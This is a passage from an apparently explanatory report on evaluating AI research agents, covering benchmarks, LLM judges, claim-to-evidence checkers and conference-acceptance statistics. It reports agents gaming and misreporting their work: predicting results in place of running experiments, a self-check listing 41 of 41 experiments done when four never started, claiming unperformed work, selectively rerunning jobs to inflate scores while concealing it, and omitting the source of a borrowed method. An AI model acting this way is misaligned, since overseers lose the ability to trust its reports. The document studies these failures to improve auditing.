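Reporting is the easiest stage to mark as complete in a stage-coverage table, because language models write fluent prose about almost anything and the person compiling the table can easily see that a manuscript exists. That person may also treat the manuscript as evidence for the earlier stages, since a results table seems to imply that the agent ran some experiments.

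The research agent in *LLM-REVal* (2025) searches the literature, proposes an idea and designs experiments, but then predicts the results instead of running the experiments. Its developers were studying automated peer review and wanted to avoid the cost of real experiments. They capped each predicted improvement at the size reported in a comparable human paper so that the results wouldn't look unfairly good. The agent still produces a finished PDF in a conference template, and someone who saw only its manuscripts would probably mark the experimentation stage as complete.

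Reviewers who see only the manuscript may not catch this. In *BadScientist* (2025), an agent wrote deliberately unsound papers and several language models reviewed them. The reviewers often flagged integrity problems but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. They were models from 2025, such as o3 and GPT-4.1, so current models may do better. But even a very good reviewer who hasn't seen the files behind a plausible number can only suspect that it is false.

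A fair standard for this stage is to pass a manuscript if everything it states about the methods and results agrees with the artifacts, even if the experiment failed. A manuscript that describes an experiment that never happened should fail, however polished it is.

### Fabrication, misattribution and selective reporting

Suppose Cedar, the invented system from earlier, trains its new method with five random seeds and gets accuracies of 81.2%, 81.9%, 82.4%, 83.0% and 84.0%. The average is 82.5%. Its manuscript could misreport this in three ways:

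| Problem | What the manuscript states | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "The method reaches 86.0%" | No run produced 86.0% |
| Misattribution | "The method averages 84.0% over five seeds" | 84.0% is the result for one seed |
| Selective reporting | "The method reached 84.0% in our run" | The logs contain four other runs, all worse |

A fabricated number doesn't come from any experiment. A misattributed number is real but belongs to a different run, metric or method. In selective reporting, every number can be correct, but the manuscript omits others that would change the reader's conclusion.

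Better record-keeping would prevent many misattributions, which can happen by accident, but it would do little to stop an agent that invents results. Result files alone can't show intent, so an auditor should describe the mismatch without suggesting a motive unless the agent's notes reveal one.

### Nine agents on fifteen open problems

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry out research nobody had yet published. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One problem is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and marking criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

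Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs. The instructions told agents all the conditions, including that every number in the new paper must trace to a log. Agents had no time limit, and those that stopped early could resume for up to five rounds. Because the scientists supplied the research direction, a coverage table should mark hypothesis generation as "direction supplied".

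An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times. The integrity check comes first, and a submission that fails it can't count as valid, however good the science looks. To pass, a submission must meet all of its integrity criteria, of which there are about 18 on average.

| Agent | Submissions that passed the integrity check, of 15 | Integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% |
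| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8; DeepSeek-V4-Pro; Kimi K3; GLM-5.3 | 0 each | 54–67% |

Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. One of these was also complete, and no submission met all the scientific conditions.

Requiring every criterion is strict, since an agent that met each of 18 criteria 95% of the time would pass the check only 40% of the time if its failures were independent. But this strictness explains little of the result. When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the criteria, the number of passes rose from 21 to 31, and the six agents in the last row still had no passes.

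The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which affected 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results. Many submissions had several of these problems.

Claude Fable 5 produced one easy-to-miss false record of completed work. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the list in the launch program instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checks like this in 58.

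GPT-5.6 Sol reported a shortfall more openly. Its new method missed the target for learning from less data and did worse than the baseline on three other materials. The agent acknowledged this, stopped improving the method and wrote the paper around the results. Lee and colleagues criticise it for giving up on the goal. The criticism is fair, but the failure was in experimentation rather than reporting. A coverage table with separate columns for the two could record that failure and still credit the agent for reporting it.

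### Real numbers from the wrong source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the released files to examine these failures, starting with the judge's verdicts on individual criteria. By those verdicts, the paper's description did not match its code 52% of the time, its numbers did not trace to recorded outputs 38% of the time, and values were hard-coded only 1% of the time. In typical cases, a paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds where the agent had used nine.

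They then labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the other 211 to the right source. Another 47 matched a value in the agent's files that belonged to something else, and six matched nothing suitable. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automated checker had already verified. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers exist in the files but come from the wrong source.

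| What the paper reports | Where the number appears in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different experiment |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's score |
| An average over three seeds | The result for a single seed |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

Even the six numbers with no source may not be fabricated. Some are quoted from earlier papers, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

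The four-in-five estimate could still make fabrication look rarer than it is, because an invented number can match something in a large set of files by coincidence. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed reported numbers slightly, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry somewhere in the files. At that rate, if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would still have appeared in the files, the same number the annotators found there.

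The individual cases are more convincing than the percentage. The score of 0.9992 belongs to the baseline in the same study, so it was probably misattributed. The match between 1.57 and the timer reading is more likely to be a coincidence, in which case the source of the 1.57 is unknown.

The analysis also covers only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It leaves out whole numbers, such as the ten in "ten seeds", which often describe how much work the agent did. The result therefore applies to reported measurements and doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that half of the submissions claimed work that never happened.

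### Tracing a number to its source

The obvious automated test is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. In the labelled samples, this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, nearly all of which were misattributed. Misattributed numbers pass because they are, by definition, somewhere in the files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' claim-to-evidence checker also compares the words around the number with the label on the matching result. It uses fixed rules and no language model. Here is how it handled a sentence reporting that "half-chain entropy", a quantity from quantum physics, rises to 0.8749 bits:

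| Step | What the checker does | Result for 0.8749 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extracts the number and the words around it | 0.8749, with words such as "half-chain", "entropy" and "bits" |
| 2 | Searches the result files for values that round to it | Two matches, one of which is 0.87487 |
| 3 | Scores how well each match's label fits the sentence | The label "half_chain_entropy_bits" scores 0.38, above the threshold of 0.12 |
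| 4 | Repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers | None of the decoys, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, scores as high |
| 5 | Gives a verdict | Certified |

The second step searches only files that programs wrote, such as logs and tables of results. It ignores the agent's notes, code and drafts, because the agent can write a number in them without running an experiment.

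The score in the third step is

score = shared words / (√(distinct words in either text) × √(words in the claim's context))

Suppose the context has nine distinct words, the label has four, and three appear in both. Together they have ten distinct words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. Long, generic labels score low because they add many words that aren't in the context.

The checker did not certify another claim, a result of 0.1000 that one paper reported for a sensor model. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold. Human annotators, who couldn't see the checker's verdict, also concluded that the number came from the wrong source.

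The decoys protect against coincidences. With them, the checker certified 1.3% of a separate set of deliberately wrong values, compared with the 18.9% it would have certified without them.

### What certification does and doesn't establish

The checker certified 85 of the labelled claims, and the annotators judged 78 of them traceable. That is a precision of 92%, compatible with a true rate from 84% to 97%. On submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable.

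The annotators were members of the research team, but their labels seem fairly reliable. Two of them labelled the same 48 claims and reached a kappa of 0.75, which rose to 0.89 after one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules.

The checker's main drawback is that it certifies only about 23% of claims. Most of the others are fine. Of the 126 labelled claims it didn't certify, the annotators traced 80 to the right source, so a reader who treated "uncertified" as "false" would reject 80 sound numbers to catch 46 unsupported ones.

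The checker often misses a valid number because of how the agent wrote the sentence or named the file. A sentence that reports several results contains many words that don't appear in any one label, which lowers the score. Sometimes a log line with similar wording outranks the correct entry. In a dense grid of similar results, the decoys may match as closely as the true value.

Certification also doesn't show that the experiment was sound, since the checker could certify an accuracy that came from training on the test data.

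A language model can cover more of the paper, but it can accept misattributed claims, which is the most serious mistake here. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the annotators. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. When the model and the checker both accepted a claim, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. An evaluator could run the checker first, use a language model to sort the remaining claims, and have a person examine the doubtful ones.

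Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 full submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. Astra's figure comes from only four of its 15 papers, partly because very large files stopped the checker from processing many submissions. Astra's papers also contained only about 28 numbers each, compared with 236 for Claude Opus 5.

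Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the judge but badly with the checker, which certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per submission for tracing numbers, so it may have examined the headline results and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they haven't labelled enough of that agent's claims to test it.

### A second judge

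The official judge in *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra, is the same model as the agent that passed most often, so its grading may be biased towards that agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

| | Opus 5.5 passes | Opus 5.5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra passes | 5 | 1 |
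| GPT-6 Astra fails | 7 | 17 |

The judges agreed on 22 of the 30 submissions, or 73%. Two judges with these pass rates would agree by chance 56% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.39.

If Opus 5.5 treated the other submissions in the same way, it would pass about 51 of the 135 (38%), compared with the official 21 (16%). The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but it shows that the official figure is the result for these agents under one particular judge.

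Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the ranking. Both judges found the fewest problems in submissions from OpenAI's agents, more in those from Anthropic's and the most in those from agents with open-weight models. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but that difference could be due to chance. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not be the only reason they disagreed.

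Nobody has settled which judge is more accurate. Lee and colleagues compared their grading with the views of the scientists who set the problems, and it matched all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had met its goal. But they asked the scientists about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, not about whether each number matched the logs, so the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of the integrity verdicts.

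Because a submission must meet every criterion to pass, a changed rating on one criterion can reverse the verdict if the submission meets all the others. Lee and colleagues had each judge grade 52 submissions four times. Opus 5.5 gave the same rating all four times on 93% of the integrity criteria, compared with 88% for GPT-6 Astra. But Opus's decision on whether a submission passed the integrity check stayed the same for only 69% of submissions, compared with 87% for Astra.

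A pass rate for reporting should therefore come with the judge's name, the number of gradings, and the rule for combining them. For this benchmark, the entry could read "21/135, GPT-6 Astra, four gradings, every criterion required". Evaluators who can afford a second judge should publish both rates and have people examine some of the cases where the judges disagree.

### Selecting the best run

A checker that traces every number perfectly can still miss selective reporting. The research group Epoch AI found an example in InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to improve on a strong baseline. Their techniques were compared with SDPO, a training method neither model had seen,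 in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

Both agents struggled to make progress and began repeating almost identical training runs, which turned their reported scores into best-of-n results.

The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In its report, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its report. Once Owen and Bye excluded the gains from the reruns, Fable 5 had made no improvement. Sol had achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after allowing for its slower training.

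An auditor needs the records of every run to catch such reruns. Luo and colleagues tested an LLM classifier on records of this kind. It checks whether the reported test score is suspiciously higher than the training and validation scores, whether the paper explains the gap, and whether the agent reported only its best run. The last check matters most for near-identical reruns, because a lucky run may not leave a suspicious gap.

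The reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. Both described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the supplied code for "SDPO", but its report didn't mention the method. An auditor who checked only the numbers would miss this, so she should also check the report's account of where the idea came from against the agent's transcript.

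InnovationEval covers one task and a few agents, so it can't show how common these practices are. Selective reporting seemed rare in *Into the Unknown*, where the relevant criteria were not met only 5% of the time. But a judge could easily overlook it if the paper never mentions the other runs.

Developers could prevent some of these problems by changing how agents write their reports. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them, which they expect would remove most of the misattribution they observed. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller record that links each claim to its evidence and includes every selection decision and human intervention. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the part of this design for comparing a manuscript's numbers with the logs had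 not been built. The scaffold should keep the list of runs, because an agent that omits failed runs from its paper could also omit them from a log it kept itself.

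## Measuring the stages together in one continuous run

An agent can pass a separate test of every stage and still fail to complete a project, because each stage of a project has to use what earlier stages produced. AutoResearchClaw is an extreme example. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, an October 2026 test of continuous workflows, its pipeline failed at the same point in both runs, once because of a missing software import and once because it had misidentified the dataset. Both times it scored zero for analysis and, with no results to write about, zero for writing, although it had written complete papers in its developers' own tests.

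Stage tests avoid this problem by giving the agent clean inputs, which may be better than any it would have produced itself. The agent also starts each stage with a fresh time budget, whereas in a continuous run it may have already spent most of its time on repairs. Multiplying the pass rates from separate stage tests therefore tends to overestimate how often the agent completes the whole workflow.

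Sometimes the only practical way to compare systems is to test them on a single stage. Liu and colleagues compared their system, AutoResearchClaw, with others at the experiment stage because most of the others couldn't reliably finish a paper without human supervision. They left out Agent Laboratory because it did not run end to end from the same inputs.

Real projects can be messier than either kind of test. *ARE-bench* takes its 75 tasks from researchers' own ongoing projects and keeps the unfinished files, outdated versions and failed attempts in the workspace. It argues that tests without this context can overestimate research agents.

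### Comparing stagewise and end-to-end runs

An evaluator can run the same agent on the same project twice, once continuously and once with each stage tested separately. Comparing the two scores for each stage helps separate weakness at that stage from errors carried over from earlier ones.

| Stagewise score | End-to-end score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The agent is weak at this stage |
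| High | Low | The agent's earlier work is holding it back |
| High | High | The agent can do the stage, and its earlier work was good enough |
| Low | High | The agent works better with its own material, or the difference is chance |

Suppose Cedar, the invented system from earlier, scores 40 for experimentation end to end and 80 stagewise. Its developers should work on improving its plans, since it can carry out a good plan well. If it scores only 45 stagewise, better plans would barely raise its end-to-end score.

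The first stage is a useful check on this reasoning. It has no earlier stages to inherit errors from, so its two scores should be about the same. A large difference would mean that something else is affecting the comparison.

### Nine systems on one project

The main project in *ResearchFlow-Eval* comes from a paper on decoding movement from brain recordings when the recorded neurons change between sessions. Systems receive a research brief and the data, then work through seven stages: literature review, research claims, method design, experiment planning, execution, results analysis and paper writing. An LLM judge rates their work from 0 to 4 on each of 99 items, comparing it with a hidden reference based on the paper.

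The judge also decides whether the work establishes ten required claims. Four concern the method, including one that the decoder's output barely changes when the neurons are listed in a different order. The other six concern experimental results, such as beating four baselines on data from all three subjects.

Five of the nine systems are general-purpose agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Kimi Code with K3, and Codex with each of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The other four use GPT-5.5. ARIS and Orchestra add research skills to Codex, while AutoResearchClaw and DeepScientist organise the workflow themselves. Each system did the project twice, and two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded both runs. The main scores are averages of these four evaluations.

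On average, the systems scored 60.9 out of 100 for design and planning, 42.2 for execution, and 45.7 for analysis and writing. Every system scored lower on execution than on design, by 6.3 to 37.7 points. Within execution, they did best at writing the software (56.8) and worst at producing results good enough to support the claims (26.8). The research-specific additions didn't help on this project. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 45.0 overall without them, and the four systems that added them to the same model scored between 21.4 and 43.0.

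### What clean inputs changed

Three of the systems also did the project one stage at a time, starting each stage with the paper's version of all the earlier work. The table gives the end-to-end score followed by the stagewise score, averaged over both runs and both judges.

| Stage | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Kimi Code, K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | 68.2 → 81.3 | 76.6 → 79.7 | 75.0 → 71.4 |
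| Research claims | 48.8 → 59.4 | 52.5 → 58.1 | 69.4 → 70.0 |
| Method design | 60.9 → 90.6 | 82.0 → 86.7 | 71.9 → 85.9 |
| Experiment planning | 46.9 → 72.9 | 62.5 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 63.0 |
| Execution | 40.5 → 60.0 | 52.5 → 83.9 | 57.9 → 76.8 |
| Results analysis | 43.8 → 80.0 | 47.5 → 60.0 | 65.0 → 70.6 |
| Paper writing | 37.5 → 55.6 | 53.1 → 44.4 | 50.6 → 47.5 |
| Overall | 45.0 → 66.3 | 57.2 → 73.9 | 59.5 → 71.7 |

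Clean inputs raised the overall scores by 21.3, 16.7 and 12.2 points, with increases in every run and under both judges. The effect of problems inherited from earlier stages was clearest for Claude Code. Its execution score rose by 31.4 points, so it was much better at running experiments than its end-to-end score suggests.

Paper writing shows the opposite pattern for Claude Code and Kimi Code, whose scores fell slightly when they had the published results to write about. Poor experiments therefore can't explain their low writing scores in the continuous runs. Perhaps writing up somebody else's work is also harder.

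Codex scored 13 points higher on the literature review in the stagewise run, although it had the same research brief in both modes. This suggests that inherited error doesn't fully explain its gain. Codex may also have put less effort into the continuous run, where it stopped after 18 minutes of the 72 hours allowed. Its seven separate stages took 73 minutes in total. Effort can't explain Claude Code's gain, because it spent less time on the stagewise run than on the continuous one.

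From the method stage onward, the stagewise inputs also include the ten claims required for success and their criteria, which the judge keeps hidden in an end-to-end run. In the first run, by Opus 5's scoring, the three systems met one, one and three claims end to end, and seven, eight and seven stagewise. Some of this improvement must come from having the claims and criteria. An evaluator could measure how much by adding a third kind of run, in which the system gets the criteria but otherwise uses its own earlier work.

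### Claims reported and claims met

During execution, each system recorded which claims it counted as established. GPT-5.6 Sol's first run reported eight successes but met three criteria. GPT-6 Astra's first run also reported eight, and Opus 5 found that the run had met four. ARIS and Orchestra each reported eight and met one. Kimi Code reported only two successes but met three criteria.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the evidence for its three successful claims within 16 minutes of starting execution. Later, the number of successes it reported rose from three to eight in about 45 minutes, but still only three met the criteria. More attempts didn't necessarily help other systems either, as DeepScientist made 34 and met no criteria.

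Overconfidence explains only part of these gaps. A system in an end-to-end run writes its own claims, so it can succeed at an easier experiment than the one the judge is looking for. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its decoder with 70% of the neurons remaining, but the required claim was about performance with 20%. It also replaced the standard baselines with its own, and its decoder still lost to one of them on the human subject.

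The nine systems had 90 required claims in total, ten each. In the first run, Opus 5 judged that 14 met their criteria, while GPT-6 Astra judged that only 5 did. In the second run, they counted 16 and 9, respectively. GPT-6 Astra wasn't favouring its own model, since in the first run it found that the system running on GPT-6 Astra had met the criteria for none of its ten claims.

Even the higher count makes the experiments look more successful than they were. Of the 14 claims Opus 5 accepted, 13 were about how the method worked. Only one of the 54 claims about experimental results met its criterion: the decoder built by GPT-6 Astra processed recordings faster than real time.

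### How the weights change the ranking

The overall score weights design and planning at 0.3, execution at 0.5, and analysis and writing at 0.2. The developers weighted execution most heavily because that is where a system tests its claims. This is reasonable, but someone looking for help with planning might prefer weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The next table recalculates the scores with those weights.

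| System | Design | Execution | Analysis and writing | Overall, published weights | Overall, 0.6 for design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 77.7 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.2 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 69.1 |
| Kimi Code, K3 | 64.2 | 57.9 | 56.4 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 49.5 |
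| ARIS | 54.1 | 36.4 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 48.3 |
| Orchestra | 51.9 | 30.8 | 40.9 | 39.2 | 45.5 |
| DeepScientist | 59.1 | 21.4 | 44.4 | 37.3 | 48.6 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 40.6 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 28.0 |

Under the published weights, Kimi Code leads Claude Code 59.5 to 57.2. With more weight on design, Claude Code leads 62.2 to 61.4. If analysis and writing keep a weight of 0.2, Claude Code takes the lead when the weight for design passes about 0.52.

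DeepScientist moves from eighth place to sixth, even though it scored zero for the quality of its results in all four evaluations. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in all three columns, so it would rank first under any choice of weights. A reader who sees only the overall scores can't tell which positions depend on the weights.

Even without changing the weights, it is unclear whether Claude Code or Kimi Code did better. Their average scores differ by only 2.3 points, each scored higher in two of the four evaluations, and Claude Code's overall score ranged from 41.6 to 74.9.

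### Disagreements between judges and a second project

The two judges ranked the systems in almost the same order but often scored the same work differently. For one stagewise run of Claude Code, Opus 5 gave the results analysis 77.5 and GPT-6 Astra gave it 7.5.

Opus 5 also gave scores that the scoring rules don't allow. A claim that misses its criterion can get at most three of the four points for completion, so a system that meets the criteria for three of its ten claims can score no more than 82.5. In the second run, Opus 5 marked three claims as met for each of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code, yet gave them completion scores of 100, 100 and 95. The effect on the overall averages is small, but evaluators could catch such contradictions automatically and have the judge grade the claims again.

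The developers tried a second project, based on a paper about forecasting time series. Eight systems ran it end to end. In the first run, which only Opus 5 graded, they together met 25 of 88 required claims. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol met all 11 of its claims, while GPT-6 Astra, the best system on the first project, met none. Clean inputs again raised the overall scores of three systems, by 9.0, 33.5 and 33.4 points. Execution was also weaker than design on average, though not for every system.

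The benefit of clean inputs therefore has some support beyond the brain-recording project, but the ranking of systems has very little. Both projects use a rubric based on one accepted solution, so they share FIRE-Bench's problems with valid alternatives and memorised answers. In these projects, a system that takes a different but valid approach could lose marks for both design and execution.

### Other tests of parts and whole tasks

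Several other benchmarks can help show how results for parts of a task relate to results for the whole. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents research questions, method outlines and incomplete code from 51 published papers. The hardest end-to-end tasks in *AstaBench* (2025) specify a hypothesis, the comparisons to make and the measurements to take, but leave the implementation to the agent. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer result on the same tasks.

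*ARAC* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested proposals, experiments and synthesis separately, supplying published material from the earlier stages each time. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) provides data and related papers for 40 projects in ten scientific fields, and its judge grades the final report against a hidden paper.

| Test | Result for parts | Result for whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kon and colleagues, May 2025 | 18.4% for design, 20.3% for implementation, 21.0% for conclusions | 1.4% correct; 0.5% correct and executable |
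| *AstaBench*, original agents, October 2025 | Up to about 70% of required steps | 0% to 3% |
| Li and colleagues, September 2026 | 82.1% of required steps | 10% (4 of 40) |
| Cui and colleagues, August 2026 | Best total over three separate stages: 67.9 of 100 | Not measured |
| *ResearchClawBench*, June 2026 | Not scored by stage | Best average 21.5, where 50 matches the paper |

The *EXP-Bench* row is for its best agent, OpenHands with o3-mini. Much stronger models have since replaced o3-mini, but the way the scores fell is still informative. Some agents wrote plausible answers without running the experiment and got partial credit for design and implementation. Requiring the design, code and conclusion to all be correct in the same task removed most of that credit. Agents also had only 40 minutes per task, so a longer limit might have improved the results.

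Most of the gap between step and whole-task completion rates on the AstaBench tasks follows from the number of steps. The tasks require 12.7 steps on average. An agent that completed each step 70% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 1% of the tasks. At 82%, it would complete about 8%, close to the 10% that Li and colleagues report.

Their system, Qiushi Engine, led the benchmark's public leaderboard on 4 September 2026 with an average score of 81.6%. The next system, which used Claude Opus 4.7, scored 65.5%. Qiushi Engine has a large lead in steps, but it completed every step in only four of 40 tasks. That result is compatible with a true completion rate of about 3% to 24%. In at least eight more tasks, it missed only one step, often a repeated run or an extra dataset. Some of these omissions matter more than others, so evaluators should list the missing steps along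 with the strict completion rate.

A single problem can cause an agent to miss several steps. One task required the agent to use the language models GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 to extract information about medications. Qiushi Engine couldn't access them, and it missed six of the 13 required steps, including the comparison between model sizes and the statistical tests. In another task, it kept repairing its software to get it working and never did the repeated runs or the ablation.

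There are two reasons for caution about the step scores. The judge gives some credit for work that never happened, since an agent that made up its research outputs scored 25.4%. A person also chose Qiushi Engine's operating mode for each task, which counts as human intervention, although the three most-used modes had almost the same average scores.

AutoResearchClaw had the best total in *ARAC* and the worst overall score in *ResearchFlow-Eval*. The two tests used different models and projects, but the inputs that ARAC supplies probably explain much of the contrast. In ARAC's experiment stage, a system receives a description of the published method and gets marks for its code and settings, not its findings. In the synthesis stage, it receives the published results. A system that crashed before producing any results could therefore still get full marks for analysing the published ones.

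Cui and colleagues call experimentation the main bottleneck, yet all 11 systems they tested earned a larger share of the available marks for experiments than for proposals. Systems in the continuous test earned a larger share for proposals. Turning a good method into code is evidently easier than getting convincing results from a method the system designed itself.

In *ResearchClawBench*, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 has the highest average score, 21.5. Its reports scored 76.4 out of 100 for professionalism. In one physics project, the OpenClaw agent scored 47 on the most direct part of the analysis, where 50 would match the paper. It left out several checks and the model that explains the errors, and scored 27.45 for the whole project. Since the judge grades only the final report, the benchmark can't show at which stage a weak project went wrong.

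### Where four research attempts stopped

Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra give a closer view of such failures in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They used six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro to develop ideas, plan experiments, evaluate results and outline papers, while Claude Code wrote the software and the text. They took four ideas as far as experiments:

| Idea | Where it stopped | What happened |
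|---|---|---|
| Coordination between agents with no joint training | Execution | The agent drifted from the planned method and misread the future-work section of the source paper |
| Planning ahead in an unpredictable simulated world | Evaluation | The agent replaced the planned search method with a simpler one when training was only 1% complete |
| A different training objective for a model of the world | Evaluation | The plan used fixed data, but the chosen baseline has to learn by interacting with its environment |
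| Detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from how much its answers vary | Finished | The method worked poorly, and the agents wrote a paper about why |

Agents4Science, the conference that required AI first authors, accepted the fourth paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions. The paper also passed the organisers' code audit. The project succeeded by producing a negative result about its original idea.

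One finished attempt out of four is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. None of the four finished without human help. Trehan and Chopra asked the source papers' authors for advice before choosing the ideas, and they stopped most of the failed experiments themselves instead of letting the agents revise them. In the successful project, people noticed faulty output that the agents had missed and did two rounds of editing with Claude Code.

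An attempt can also stop at a later stage than the one where it first went wrong. The third idea reached evaluation, but its plan was unworkable before the first experiment. A table that recorded only "failed at evaluation" would lead developers to look for the problem in the wrong stage, so evaluators should record both the earliest error they can find and the point where the run ended.

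## Judging the finished research

The simplest way to judge a research agent is to ask experts whether its paper deserves publication. But their single verdict covers all five stages, so a rejection doesn't show which stage went wrong. Acceptance means only that the reviewers found nothing bad enough to reject. Reviewers usually see only the manuscript, which can look better than the files behind it, as Zhang and colleagues found in ResearchArena.

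### Three manuscripts at a workshop

Yamada and colleagues submitted three manuscripts written by the later version of The AI Scientist to a 2025 ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results. The organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One manuscript, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two manuscripts fell short of the threshold. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned from the start, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. Nature published the work in March 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Nature news story.

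The developers chose the three manuscripts themselves, from this pool:

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25, shared with the next row | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | (same 25) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

The researchers first picked ideas that suited the workshop and seemed feasible for current models. They then dropped experiments whose code had errors or didn't test the hypothesis. Finally, they looked for drafts that had working citations, included all their figures and stayed within the page limit.

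The developers' check on the code matters most for interpreting the acceptance, because they discarded experiments that didn't match the idea before the workshop's review. The reviewers then read only manuscripts, so the acceptance can't show how often the system's experiments match its papers.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If three papers each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). We would expect about two acceptances, and one or none would get in 22% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with three average submissions, or with somewhat weaker ones. At the main ICLR conference, which accepted 32% of papers, at least one of three average submissions would get in 69% of the time.

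Writing an average workshop paper was still an achievement for a 2025 system, since most of the competing papers presumably came from human researchers. The developers are also careful in their claims. Their own researchers judged that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

### Two committees, one conference

A stricter venue makes an acceptance more impressive, as with Zochi's paper at ACL, but a single decision still depends partly on luck. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending some submissions to two separate committees. Yamada and colleagues give the counts for 2021, when about 10% of submissions went to both:

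| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 462 |

The committees agreed on 73% of the papers, mainly because both rejected most of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.31. The second committee rejected 107 (52%) of the 206 papers that the first accepted. Kirgis and colleagues add that about half of the variation in review scores was subjective.

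The errors in the other direction matter more for judging agents. The second committee accepted 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. If a developer submitted three papers like these, the chance that a second committee would accept at least one would be about 43%, assuming independent decisions. With ten papers, it would be about 85%. Papers by the first version of The AI Scientist cost about $10 to $15 each, so a developer could easily produce ten, submit them all and announce only the success.

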